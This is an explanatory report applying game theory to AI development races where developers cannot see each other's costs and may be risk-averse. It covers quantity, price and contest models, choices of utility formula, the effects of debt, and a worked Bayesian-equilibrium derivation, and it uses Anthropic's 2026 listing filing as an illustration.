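# AI Development Races When Developers Do Not Know Each Other's Costs and Are Risk-Averse

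## AI developers as rivals who do not know each other's costs

In an AI development race, a few organisations each try to build more capable AI systems sooner than the others. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can gain speed by skimping on safety precautions.

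An AI developer knows roughly what it pays to train and run its own systems but has to guess what its rivals pay. Its owners and managers may also prefer a modest, dependable profit to a riskier one that is higher on average. If developers cannot see each other's costs and dislike uncertain profit, do they race less and spend more on safety?

A risk-averse AI developer that is unsure of its rivals' costs might well hold back, but it might also spend more if extra speed insures it against losing the market. Disliking uncertain profit also does not make a developer care about harm to other people. To predict what developers will do, we have to specify exactly what they cannot see about each other, what they are competing over and what they want.

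### What a rival can see

The main input of a leading AI developer is compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), and its price varies by customer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write that cloud providers regularly offer subsidies that differ by firm, and cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. Two developers can therefore pay different amounts to run the same chips without either knowing how large the difference is. A rival also cannot easily tell how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute, because that depends on training methods the developer may keep secret.

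The cost of making a system safe is even harder to observe. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. An audit can confirm that a control exists without revealing its cost to competitors.

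Rivals learn something about a firm's capabilities from its releases, but only after a delay. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the gap between the systems that AI firms have deployed and the ones they hold internally as a fixed delay before rivals can observe a new capability. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds. Even after a prompt release, rivals would see what a system can do but would have to guess what it cost to build.

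Rivals can infer a little about a developer's costs from its prices. If a developer never sells at a loss, its cost of serving a customer is no higher than its price, but this inference fails if it sells below cost to gain users. Economists can estimate costs better in older industries. Aryal and Zincenko (2023), in *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information*, treated 20 major oil-producing countries as competing firms and used monthly data from 1992 to 2019 to estimate how their costs vary. They reasoned that everyone may know the price of steel, while equipment rental rates and capital costs probably stay private. By their estimate, the deadweight loss (the value that buyers and sellers together forgo because output is inefficient) was 16.3% higher than it would have been if every firm's costs were known, so hidden costs can matter a good deal. But their method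 used 28 years of data on an unchanging product, and no comparable data exist for frontier AI.

A *private cost* is a cost whose value only the developer knows. The developer's rivals know only its probability distribution, which gives the possible values and the chance of each.

### Quantities, prices and prizes

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions affect the others' profits. In *quantity competition*, or Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to supply, and the total supply then determines the price. Suppose two developers, A and B, sell access to interchangeable systems, the price is 100 minus the total number of units on sale, and each unit costs A 30 to supply. If A expects B to sell 25 units, A's profit on *q* units is *q*(100 − 30 − 25 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 22.5. That output is A's *best response*, the most profitable choice given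 what it expects its rival to do.

Now suppose each developer knows its own cost, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be 30 or 50. A cannot respond to B's actual output, so it responds to the average. Suppose both developers follow the rule of selling 25 units if their cost is 30 and 15 if it is 50. The average rival then sells 20 units, and against 20 the best output is (100 − 30 − 20)/2 = 25 for a developer with a cost of 30, and (100 − 50 − 20)/2 = 15 for one with a cost of 50. So if one developer follows the rule, the other does best by following it too. This is a *Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of rules that tell each player how to act given its own cost, where each rule is a best response to the others given beliefs about rivals' costs. The idea belongs to the theory of games with incomplete information, which John Harsanyi pioneered in 1967–68 (Bonanno 2015). Aryal and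 Zincenko prove that their oil-market model has exactly one such equilibrium, in which a firm's output falls linearly as its own cost rises.

If both developers knew each other's costs, a developer with a cost of 30 would sell about 23 units against a rival with the same cost and 30 against a rival with a cost of 50. When costs are secret, it sells 25 in either case, which is more than it would otherwise sell against the strong rival and less than it would sell against the weak one. Developer A can work out B's cost from the market price, but only after choosing how much to sell. If A has sold 25 units and the price settles at 60, B must have sold 15, so its cost is 50.

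The example assumes that both developers know the odds. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, point out that this is rarely true in practice. In their model, firms learn the odds by playing repeatedly, and everyone's true costs become public after each round. AI developers don't regularly learn each other's true costs, so their beliefs about each other could stay wrong for a long time.

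In *price competition*, or Bertrand competition, firms set prices and buyers choose the cheaper one. Suppose A and B bid for one large contract, and A's cost is 30. If A knew that B's cost was 50, it could ask 49 and win. If it knew that B's cost was also 30, undercutting would push the price down to 30 and leave no profit. When A does not know B's cost, it has to weigh a higher margin against a smaller chance of winning. *Stability Beyond Minty* (2026) therefore defines a firm's strategy as a function from its own cost to its price. It assumes that the firms' costs are statistically independent, explicitly to keep the analysis tractable. This assumption looks doubtful for AI, because a developer that finds chips expensive has some reason to think that its rivals do too.

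AI firms pay up front for a chance to be first, which neither kind of market captures. This part of AI development is a *contest*, in which firms spend money for a chance at a prize and don't get it back whether they win or lose. Suppose developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If B spends 25, A does best by also spending 25, which gives it an average profit of 25. Spending 20 or 30 would give about 24.5. The average of 25 comes from two equally likely outcomes, a gain of 75 and a loss of 25. If B may have cheaper compute, A also does not know how much performance B's 25 has bought.

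### What risk aversion does

An *expected-profit firm*, which economists call risk-neutral, ranks its options by average profit and ignores how much profit could vary. A *risk-averse firm* maximises the expected value of a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of profit adds utility, but less than the one before.

If a risk-averse firm holds a gamble that pays 0 or 100 at even odds, and its utility is the square root of what it receives, its expected utility is 5, the average of 0 and 10. A sure payment of 25 also gives a utility of 5, so the firm values the gamble at 25, its *certainty equivalent*, although the average payout is 50. A firm that maximizes expected profit would not sell the gamble for less than 50.

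The effect of risk aversion depends on the kind of competition. In the quantity example, a developer with a cost of 30 earns 500 if its rival's cost is low and 750 if it is high. The average is 625, and with square-root utility the certainty equivalent is about 619, so risk aversion makes little difference. In the contest, suppose A has exactly 25 and stakes all of it. It finishes with 0 or 100, the same gamble as above, which it values at the 25 it started with. It is therefore indifferent between entering and staying out, even though entering would gain it 25 on average. With these invented numbers, the winner-take-all prize creates far more risk than not knowing the rival's cost.

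Under square-root utility, a firm becomes less averse to risk as it gets richer. With 1,000 in reserve, it values the same gamble at 49.4, nearly the full average. Modellers who want risk aversion not to depend on wealth use exponential utility instead. *On the Information Exchange between Risk-Averse Firms* (Sakai, 2020) sets utility equal to 1 − exp(−*R*Π), where Π is profit and *R* measures aversion to profit risk at every level of wealth. This is called *constant absolute risk aversion*. With *R* = 0.01, the gamble is worth about 38 whether the firm has 1,000 in reserve or nothing.

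In the AI literature, a model that uses "expected utility" may not represent risk aversion separately. Teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues maximise expected utility, but the utilities are numbers assigned to whole outcomes: 1 for building a safe AI, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does much the same, with 1 for a safe win, a lower value for a safe loss, and a penalty for loss of control that may exceed the value of winning. These utilities do not depend on any sum of money, so they cannot separate how bad it is to lose from how much a team dislikes not knowing whether it will lose.

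### Profit risk and disaster risk

In economics, a risk-averse AI developer dislikes uncertainty about its own profit (*profit risk*). The term does not imply that the developer is careful about safety, as it would in ordinary speech. *Disaster risk* is the probability that an unsafe system causes serious harm, to its developer and perhaps to everyone. The two risks overlap only to the extent that a disaster costs the developer money.

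Published models differ widely in how harm from AI affects the developer's own payoff. In the laboratory game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development lets a company advance faster but can trigger a setback that wipes out the winner's payoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to the two firms only because it permanently ends both firms' profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) leaves out catastrophes and treats toxic output or bad advice as a running cost that grows with sales.

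A firm can want to avoid disaster without being risk-averse. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about average discounted profit, but they will not race forever if the hazard is high enough, because they would earn nothing after a disaster ended the market.

The reverse case is more troubling. Suppose a developer expects a profit of 100 but faces a 1% chance of an accident that reduces it to zero. A firm that maximizes expected profit would pay up to 1 to remove the danger. A risk-averse firm with square-root utility would pay up to 1.99, about twice as much. But if the same accident would cost other people 10,000, removing the danger is worth another 100 to them on average, and neither firm counts that benefit. Gan makes the corresponding point about AI laboratories, each of which bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds.

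### Hidden costs and hidden capabilities

In AI race models with hidden information, the hidden variable is usually capability. In *Racing to the precipice*, each team draws a capability at random and chooses a level of safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also keeps capability hidden, but makes the outcome depend partly on chance. Its *decisiveness* parameter sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. In both models, developers receive their capability by chance rather than paying for it.

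Jensen and colleagues object that real developers have to buy their performance, and in their model a hidden cost can have the same effect as a hidden capability when budgets are fixed. Performance equals *k* times *X* to the power *β*, where *X* is the compute that a developer devotes to performance and *k* measures how productively it uses that compute. Suppose *k* is 1, *β* is one half, and two developers have 100 each to spend. A pays 1 per unit of compute, so it gets 100 units and a performance of 10. B pays 4 per unit, so it gets 25 units and a performance of 5. If the chance of winning is proportional to performance, A wins two times in three. It would win just as often if it paid the same price as B and had a *k* of 2.

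Once developers choose their own budgets, the equivalence fails. A developer with cheap compute can use the advantage to win, to make its system safer, or to keep the savings. In the capability models, safety always reduces performance one for one. A developer that bought its capability and loses the race also loses the money it spent, whereas a team that started with its capability loses only the prize. That extra loss is part of the developer's profit risk, so it is not enough to rename the variable in a hidden-capability model and add risk aversion.

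### Which parts have published models

| Work | Setting | What rivals cannot see | What each player maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | AI race | Capability (in two of three versions) | Expected utility of whole outcomes |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Race between states for a technology such as AI | Capability (in two of three versions) | Expected payoff of whole outcomes |
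| Jensen and colleagues | AI race with paid-for compute | Nothing | Expected payoff minus spending |
| Fudenberg and Koh | AI race over time | Internal capability, for a fixed delay (in one version) | Expected discounted profit |
| Tsoy | Quantity competition among firms that use AI | Nothing | Profit |
| Aryal and Zincenko | Quantity competition, oil | Cost | Expected profit |
| Sakai | Quantity competition, general | Cost | Expected concave utility of profit |
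| Tao and Xu | Price competition, general | Cost | Risk-adjusted payoff |

No published model appears to combine an AI race, private costs and risk-averse developers, though this is based on a limited search of preprints. Some related papers cover parts of the combination. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes regulating AI firms through an all-pay auction, which is closely related to a contest, in which the bidders have incomplete information about each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines whether people's own risk preferences explain unsafe choices, but it is an experiment and does not model firms. Even in general oligopoly theory, hidden costs and risk aversion are rarely combined. Sakai complained in 2020 that work on information sharing between firms simply assumed that firms maximise expected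 profit, and he suspected that the difficulty of the computations had deterred researchers from doing otherwise. Any result in this report for the full combination is therefore a new calculation from the published parts, and is labelled as such.

Building the combined model starts with deciding what the developers maximise. The next step is to solve for their output, or for prices and research spending where a single developer takes the market, and to add spending on safety. The model can then be extended to cover a race over time, in which developers can slow down or stop, and the effect of making them disclose what they know. Finally, its predictions can be tested against experiments and company records.

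## Deciding whether a developer is risk-averse

A company that turns down a gamble with a high average payoff usually does so because the average leaves out a cost, or because of the interests of the people who run the company. Suppose a developer owes 50 and can choose between a sure profit of 60 and an equal chance of 30 or 100. The gamble averages 65. But with a profit of 30 the developer can't pay its debt, and the resulting lawyers' bills, staff departures and nervous customers cost it another 20. That lowers the gamble's average to 55, so the sure 60 is better. A modeller who recorded only the 30 and the 100 would call this developer risk-averse, although it is maximising its average profit after all costs.

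### Costs that look like risk aversion

Bickel (2006) argues in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* that a company's utility function is a modelling shortcut for costs of this kind. He estimated how much risk aversion three of these costs could produce in large public companies, measuring it by *risk tolerance*, a sum of money equal to 1/*R*. To avoid a small gamble, a firm will give up roughly the gamble's variance divided by twice its risk tolerance, so a firm with a very high tolerance behaves almost like an expected-profit firm.

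The cost of financial distress, as in the example above, produces very little risk aversion. In Bickel's main case, a company has a 1.5% chance of distress and would lose 20% of its value if that happened. Its risk tolerance is 5.6 times its value, so it would pay less than 0.1% of its value to avoid a gamble with an average gain of zero and a standard deviation of 10% of its value.

If a project fails and cash runs short, a developer that depends on its next funding round has to sell shares to investors who know less about its prospects and may offer too little, or drop research that would have been profitable. A shortfall therefore hurts the developer more than an equal windfall helps it. Even so, when raising one more dollar costs 16 cents, Bickel finds a risk tolerance of nearly 1.5 times the company's market value. If raising that dollar cost another full dollar, the tolerance would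 still be 0.375 times market value. These figures come from established companies, and a young laboratory that has to raise a large part of its value every year could be more cautious.

Managers are a stronger reason to expect a company to be risk-averse. Shareholders tie managers' pay to results so that they work hard, which exposes managers to a risk they cannot spread across many employers. Shareholders must either pay them extra to bear this risk or accept that they will avoid it. In Bickel's model, the company's risk tolerance equals the manager's own tolerance divided by the manager's share of each gain. A manager with a tolerance of $10 million who gains $5 for every $1,000 that shareholders gain would run the company with a tolerance of $2 billion. Bickel's estimates of company tolerance fall between 4% and 20% of market value for some oil, drug and chemical companies, and reach about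 five times market value for others. The estimates differ mainly because chief executives hold very different amounts of stock, which Bickel uses to infer their wealth. He assumes that all of them are equally risk-averse and keep the same share of their wealth outside the company, and changing either assumption would shift every estimate.

Managers may also change the kind of risk that a company takes. Acharya and Bisin (2009), in *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value*, point out that a manager can trade to offset exposure to the whole stock market, but not exposure to the company's own projects. Managers therefore pass up unusual projects in favour of standard ones that rise and fall with the market. This suggests that a cautious manager at an AI company might copy the industry's usual way of scaling up models, even at great expense, and avoid a cheaper but less conventional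 line of research.

A company may not have a single attitude to risk. Smith (2004), in *Corporate Risk Attitudes*, notes that managers in the same firm often differ considerably, so one unit may reject an investment that another would accept. A single *R* for a developer therefore at best approximates the risk attitude of whoever makes the decision being modelled.

### Why owners may not mind

The main argument against risk aversion is that shareholders can spread their money across many companies. If 100 companies each face an independent, even gamble between 0 and 100, an investor with 1% of each receives 50 on average, with a standard deviation of only 5. Such an investor wants every company to maximise average profit. In a passage that Bickel quotes, Smith concluded that large corporations should be essentially risk-neutral toward all but the largest risks specific to them.

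This argument applies unusually well to a race between AI developers. In the contest described earlier, one developer gains 75 and the other loses 25, so an investor who owns half of both gets 25 whoever wins. The investor can't avoid the risk that the prize is worth less than expected, because then both companies lose. Risk about who wins should therefore be treated separately from risk about how much AI will earn, since only the latter should concern a diversified shareholder.

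Limited liability can make owners seek risk, because they lose no more than they invested, and creditors take whatever is left once a company cannot pay its debts. If a firm owes 50 and has to choose between a sure profit of 60 and an even gamble between 0 and 110, the sure profit leaves its owners 10 after the debt is paid, while the gamble leaves them 30 on average. The owners therefore get a higher average return from the gamble, even though it lowers the firm's average profit from 60 to 55.

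| | Sure profit of 60 | Gamble between 0 and 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 60 | 55 |
| Owners' average share | 10 | 30 |
| Creditors' average share | 50 | 25 |

The gamble destroys 5 on average, but it also moves 20 from creditors to owners. Risk-averse owners may want it too. With square-root utility and no other wealth, they value the gamble at 15 and the sure profit at 10.

### Debt and aggressive competition

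Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, modeled how debt affects competition. Two firms with risk-neutral shareholders first choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before either knows whether the market will be strong or weak.

A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Developer A has a unit cost of 30 and expects B to sell 20 units. The price will be 110 minus total output in a strong market or 90 minus total output in a weak one, with equal probability. Without debt, A does best by selling 25 units, which earns 875 in a strong market and 375 in a weak one. If A owes 500, its owners get nothing in a weak market, where it can earn at most 400. They therefore choose to sell 30 units, the best output for a strong market. Profit rises to 900 in a strong market and falls to 300 in a weak one. This raises the owners' average share from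 187.5 to 200 and lowers the creditors' from 437.5 to 400.

If B can see A's debt, it expects A to produce the 5 extra units and cuts its own output by 2.5, which helps A. Brander and Lewis show that each firm will therefore deliberately take on some debt, even though lenders foresee the danger and charge for it. When both firms borrow, both produce more, which lowers the price for both.

This result depends on extra output being worth most in good times. Debt has the opposite effect when an extra unit of spending earns most in bad times. Brander and Lewis give advertising as a possible example, since a firm may need it most when demand is low. Extra computing capacity is probably more like output, because a developer gains most from it when demand for AI is high. By this logic, a heavily indebted developer would buy more compute than one without debt.

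Later models disagree about how generally debt makes firms more aggressive. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly*, found that debt still raises output if bankruptcy carries a fixed cost, but that the relationship is U-shaped if the cost is proportional. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* assumes that borrowers know more than their lenders, and finds that the resulting cost of finance outweighs the limited-liability effect and makes indebted firms less aggressive. Povel and Raith (2004) list published models on both sides. A modeller therefore needs to know how much a developer owes, what lenders can see and what default would cost to predict even whether debt makes the developer more or less aggressive.

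### Choosing a formula

A modeller who has reason to think a developer avoids risk has to choose a formula for that risk aversion. The common formulas can give very different values for the same gamble. The comparison below applies each formula to two gambles that are free to enter: a 50% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 1,000, both paying nothing otherwise.

| Objective | 50% chance of 100 | 10% chance of 1,000 |
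|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 50 | 100 |
| Exponential utility, *R* = 0.01 | 38 | 10.5 |
| Square-root utility, no other wealth | 25 | 10 |
| Average minus *R*/2 times variance, *R* = 0.01 | 37.5 | −350 |
| Average of the worst 20% of outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case, if the true chance may be half the stated one | 25 | 50 |

Exponential utility (constant absolute risk aversion) is convenient but wrong over long periods, because companies tolerate larger gambles as they grow. In Bickel's sample, a company with ten times the market value has about eight times the risk tolerance. If a modeller keeps risk tolerance *R* fixed while a developer's value rises tenfold, the modelled developer will be far too risk-averse by the end.

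Square-root utility belongs to the family with *constant relative risk aversion*, in which a firm cares about gains and losses as a share of its wealth. The number *γ* measures how risk-averse the firm is. It is one half for the square root, and many economists put it between 2 and 4 for individuals. These formulas let a firm take larger risks as it grows, but they can imply an extreme aversion to ruin. With *γ* = 3, a firm worth 100 that faced a 1% chance of falling to 1 would pay about 90 to remove that risk. If *γ* is 1 or more, the firm would refuse every gamble that might leave it with nothing, so a start-up that could lose everything would never enter a race.

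Mean-variance objectives subtract a penalty for variance from average profit. If profit is normally distributed, they give exactly the same answer as exponential utility, and they are much easier to solve. But profit from a race for a single large prize is far from normally distributed. The −350 in the table means that the firm would pay to avoid a free ticket that cannot lose money, because the chance of a huge gain increases the variance and therefore the penalty.

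*Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%. It suits a developer whose lenders or regulators care only about bad years. With a 20% cutoff, the prize in a contest has no effect on this measure if the chance of losing exceeds 20%.

Conditional value at risk also has a problem when costs are private. Liu (2026), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, studies a broad class of risk measures that includes it, and notes that the plan that looks best before a player learns its own type (here, its cost) may not look best afterwards. Suppose a developer values each plan at the average of its worst 75% of outcomes, and its cost is equally likely to be high or low. If its cost is high, it earns nothing. If its cost is low, it can take a sure 60 or an even gamble between 50 and 100. Before learning its cost, it values the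 plan to take the sure 60 at 20 and the plan to gamble at 16.7, so it plans to take the sure 60. Once it learns that its cost is low, it values the gamble at 66.7 and switches to it. A developer that maximises expected utility would never change its plan in this way.

The last row of the table represents aversion to unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A firm that doesn't know how often rivals have cheap compute may plan for the least favourable odds it thinks possible. *Ambiguity aversion as a route to randomness in a duopoly game* (Radi and Gardini, 2023) models an extreme case, in which two firms don't know whether they face one competitor or several and choose output for the worst case. If each also assumes that its rival will repeat its last output, production can swing chaotically, and the firms then fail to earn the profit that their caution should have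 guaranteed. The assumption of unknown odds is realistic for AI developers, but the result depends heavily on which odds the modeller treats as possible.

Of these, exponential utility is the best starting point for a model with private costs. It gives the same ranking before and after a developer learns its cost, and when *R* is close to zero, the developer behaves almost like a firm that maximizes expected profit. A developer's choices also don't depend on its wealth, so rivals don't have to guess each other's reserves as well as costs.

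### Developers in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented example of a laboratory funded by investors, because it filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the filing reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes most of the loss to an accounting rule under which the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares rose with the company's value. By his reading, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in that period and has $131 billion on hand.

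Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash. Mowshowitz puts its promised spending on compute at roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times reports that this includes at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029, with payments to SpaceXAI of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Many of these costs are fixed, while most of Anthropic's revenue depends on customer usage. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

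In a bad year, a promise to buy compute works much like the debt of 50 in the earlier example. It gives the company a reason to avoid running short of cash, and its owners a reason to give less weight to the outcomes in which it does. Neither effect should be strong while the cash lasts, since $131 billion would cover the SpaceXAI payments alone for about three and a half years.

The people who control a developer matter more than its outside shareholders in deciding whether it is risk-averse. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held through a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. Outside shareholders with diversified portfolios therefore can't outvote the founders or force a takeover if they find Anthropic too cautious.

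Bickel left founding chief executives out of his data, but his formula can be applied to a founder whose whole fortune is in the company. A founder with 2% of the shares is twice as rich as one with 1%, and so tolerates twice as much risk, but also bears twice as much of every gain and loss. The size of the stake therefore cancels out, and the company's risk tolerance is its market value divided by the founder's *γ*. Bickel's central value for *γ* is 6. Press reports have suggested a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. At $1.5 trillion, its risk tolerance would be $250 billion. The company would pay about $0.2 billion to avoid an even gamble of gaining or losing $10 billion, but about $330 billion to avoid one of $500 billion. This is an illustration, since founders may well have money elsewhere, but it suggests that risk aversion matters little for a single product or training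 run and a great deal for a bet on the whole race.

A different model fits an AI unit inside a large profitable company, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet. The parent can absorb a failed project and the unit doesn't depend on funding rounds, so expected profit is a sensible default. The modeller should still apply the objective to the parent's whole profit. Suppose the parent's existing business is equally likely to earn 100 or, if AI displaces it, 40. An AI project costs 32 and pays 60 only if the displacement happens, so it loses 2 on average and would look reckless if judged on its own. With the project, the parent earns 68 in either case. Without it, a risk-averse parent with *R* = 0.01 values its uncertain profit the same as a certain profit of about 65.6. It therefore invests, although a parent maximising expected profit would not.

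Mission clauses and non-profit control require a different change to the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. If trustees care about harm to the public, the model should add that harm to the company's objective, because raising *R* would only make the company more careful with its own profit. In the earlier example, an accident has a 1% chance of wiping out a profit of 100 and costing other people 10,000. An expected-profit firm that also counted a tenth of the outside harm would pay up to 11 to prevent the accident, while a firm with square-root utility that counted none of it would pay up to 1.99.

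It is uncertain how much weight the trust adds. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule it and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. The filing's warnings are also inconclusive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its acknowledgement of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong. One warning bears directly on limited liability. International Business Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for Anthropic to insure. Victims would bear any losses beyond what the company is worth, much as creditors do in a bankruptcy.

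### Signs of a wrong choice

A badly chosen *R* often looks reasonable until someone applies it to a gamble of a different size. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, repeats an example from the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A person with exponential utility is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21, which seems only mildly cautious and implies an *R* of about 0.069. Since utility of the form 1 − exp(−*R*Π) can never exceed 1, and the sure $7 gives 0.38, this person would take the $7 over any gamble with less than a 38% chance of winning, whatever the prize. If profits are measured in billions, a developer with the same *R* would take a sure $7 billion over a one-in-three chance of $10 trillion, and no company that chose this way would be in an AI race.

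Rabin proves that the problem goes beyond exponential utility. Anyone who maximises a concave utility of wealth, and who at every level of wealth would turn down a 50-50 gamble of losing $100 or gaining $110, must also turn down a 50-50 gamble of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes the reply that the problem disappears if utility depends on income instead of wealth. A model of profit could use that reply against Rabin's general theorem, but the exponential form would still have the problem because Hansson's example involves only gains. Replacing expected utility may not help either, because Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar absurdities arise under many alternatives.

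Rules of thumb for companies fail the same test. Bickel applied three of them to ExxonMobil's 2005 accounts and got risk tolerances of $241 million, $18.5 billion and $70.4 billion, depending on whether the rule used the exploration budget, the book value or the market value. A gamble with equal chances of gaining $1 billion or losing $800 million is worth $100 million on average. ExxonMobil would accept it with either of the two higher tolerances, but with the lowest it would pay about $630 million to avoid it, which is hard to believe of a company then worth $352 billion.

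A fitted *R* can also be negative. Suppose the indebted firm from earlier chooses the gamble between 0 and 110 over a sure 60, and a modeller fits exponential utility to its total profit. Only values of *R* below about −0.003 fit the choice, which would mean that the firm enjoys risk for its own sake. If the modeller instead subtracts the debt of 50 and counts only what the owners receive, an ordinary *R* of 0.01 fits the choice, because those owners value the gamble at about 26 and the sure profit at 10.

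## Working out how much output each developer chooses

Developers that compete by choosing how much to sell will sell less if they dislike uncertain profit, but only a few percent less for plausible degrees of risk aversion. A rival's hidden cost affects a developer only by changing how much the rival sells, and therefore the market price. The resulting swings in profit are usually small compared with the profit itself.

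Output here means serving capacity, the amount of AI use a developer can supply to customers in a given period. Developers order chips and data-centre space well before they know what that capacity will earn, so quantity competition is a reasonable model of how they sell it. The model covers only the sale of existing systems, not the race to build new ones.

### Developers that care only about average profit

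The two developers, 1 and 2, sell *x*₁ and *x*₂ units at a price of *a* − *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each has a unit cost *k* that only it knows. Costs have a mean *m*, a variance *v* (the average squared distance from the mean) and a correlation *r* between the two developers. A developer learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own if *r* is 0, while the two costs are always equal if *r* is 1.

Developer 1 earns *x*₁(*a* − *k* − *x*₁ − *x*₂). If it maximises its average profit, its best response is

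*x*₁ = (*a* − *k* − expected *x*₂)/2.

To find rules that are best responses to each other, suppose both developers follow a straight line, *x* = *B* − *A*(*k* − *m*). *B* is then a developer's average output, and *A* is how much it cuts output for each unit by which its cost exceeds the average. A developer with cost *k* expects its rival's cost to be *m* + *r*(*k* − *m*), and so expects its rival to sell *B* − *rA*(*k* − *m*). Putting this into the best response gives

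*x* = [(*a* − *m* − *B*) − (1 − *rA*)(*k* − *m*)]/2.

This has to be the same line as the one both developers were supposed to follow. The constant parts match if *B* = (*a* − *m* − *B*)/2, so *B* = (*a* − *m*)/3. The parts that depend on cost match if *A* = (1 − *rA*)/2, so *A* = 1/(2 + *r*). The equilibrium rule is therefore

*x* = (*a* − *m*)/3 − (*k* − *m*)/(2 + *r*).

In the earlier quantity example, *a* is 100, *m* is 40, *v* is 100 and *r* is 0. The formula then gives *B* = 20 and *A* = 0.5, so a developer with a cost of 30 produces 25 and one with a cost of 50 produces 15, as before.

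The rule depends on the rival's average output, not on its spread. If developer 1 sells 25 units, it earns 125 more than average when its rival sells 5 fewer units than expected, and 125 less when its rival sells 5 more. These differences cancel out, so an expected-profit developer behaves as if its rival were certain to sell the average amount. The same holds in larger and less symmetrical markets. In Aryal and Zincenko's model, any number of firms can have different cost distributions, and each still responds only to its rivals' average costs.

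Each developer would also sell 20 units on average if both costs were public, so secrecy alone doesn't reduce average output. Any fall in the average has to come from secrecy and risk aversion together.

### Adding risk aversion

Sakai solves the same game for two firms with exponential utility, revising a paper he wrote with Akihito Yoshizumi in 1991. He assumes costs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Developer 1's profit is then also normally distributed for any output it chooses, and its certainty equivalent is its average profit minus *R*/2 times the variance of its profit.

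That variance depends on the developer's own output. If the price turns out 5 lower than expected, a developer selling 10 units loses 50, and one selling 20 units loses 100. The standard deviation of profit is proportional to output, so the variance is proportional to output squared. The only thing developer 1 doesn't know is *x*₂, whose variance, after developer 1 has inferred what it can from its own cost, is *A*²*v*(1 − *r*²). Its certainty equivalent is therefore

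*x*₁(*a* − *k* − *x*₁ − expected *x*₂) − (*R*/2)*x*₁²*A*²*v*(1 − *r*²),

and the output that maximises this is

*x*₁ = (*a* − *k* − expected *x*₂)/(2 + *Rv*(1 − *r*²)*A*²).

The only change from the expected-profit case is that the divisor is now larger than 2. A larger divisor lowers output. It also makes output less sensitive to the developer's own cost and to what it expects its rival to sell. Matching this to a straight line, as before, gives Sakai's two equations:

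*Rv*(1 − *r*²)*A*³ + (2 + *r*)*A* = 1

*B* = (*a* − *m*)/(3 + *Rv*(1 − *r*²)*A*²).

The left side of the first equation rises steadily with *A*, so the equation has exactly one solution, which trial and error finds quickly. Sakai also gives an exact formula for *A*, but it has a misprint. The term he calls *L* should be 4(2 + *r*)³/(27*Q*), where *Q* is *Rv*(1 − *r*²).

This example is a new calculation from these equations. It keeps *a* = 100, *m* = 40, *v* = 100 and *r* = 0, but assumes costs are normally distributed and sets *R* = 0.03125. Then *A* is 0.4, because 2 × 0.4 + 3.125 × 0.4³ = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Average output is 60/3.5, or 17.14, compared with 20 when *R* is zero. A developer with a cost of 30 sells 21.1 units instead of 25, while one with a cost of 50 sells 13.1 instead of 15. The low-cost developer cuts back more because it has more units exposed to a fall in price.

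Each developer's caution reduces how much the other cuts output. If developer 2 kept to its old rule, developer 1 would cut its average output from 20 to 14.4. But developer 2 cuts back too, which raises the price and makes it worthwhile for developer 1 to sell more. Developer 2's output also becomes steadier, with a standard deviation of 4 units instead of 5, so developer 1 faces less risk. Both developers end up with an average output of 17.1.

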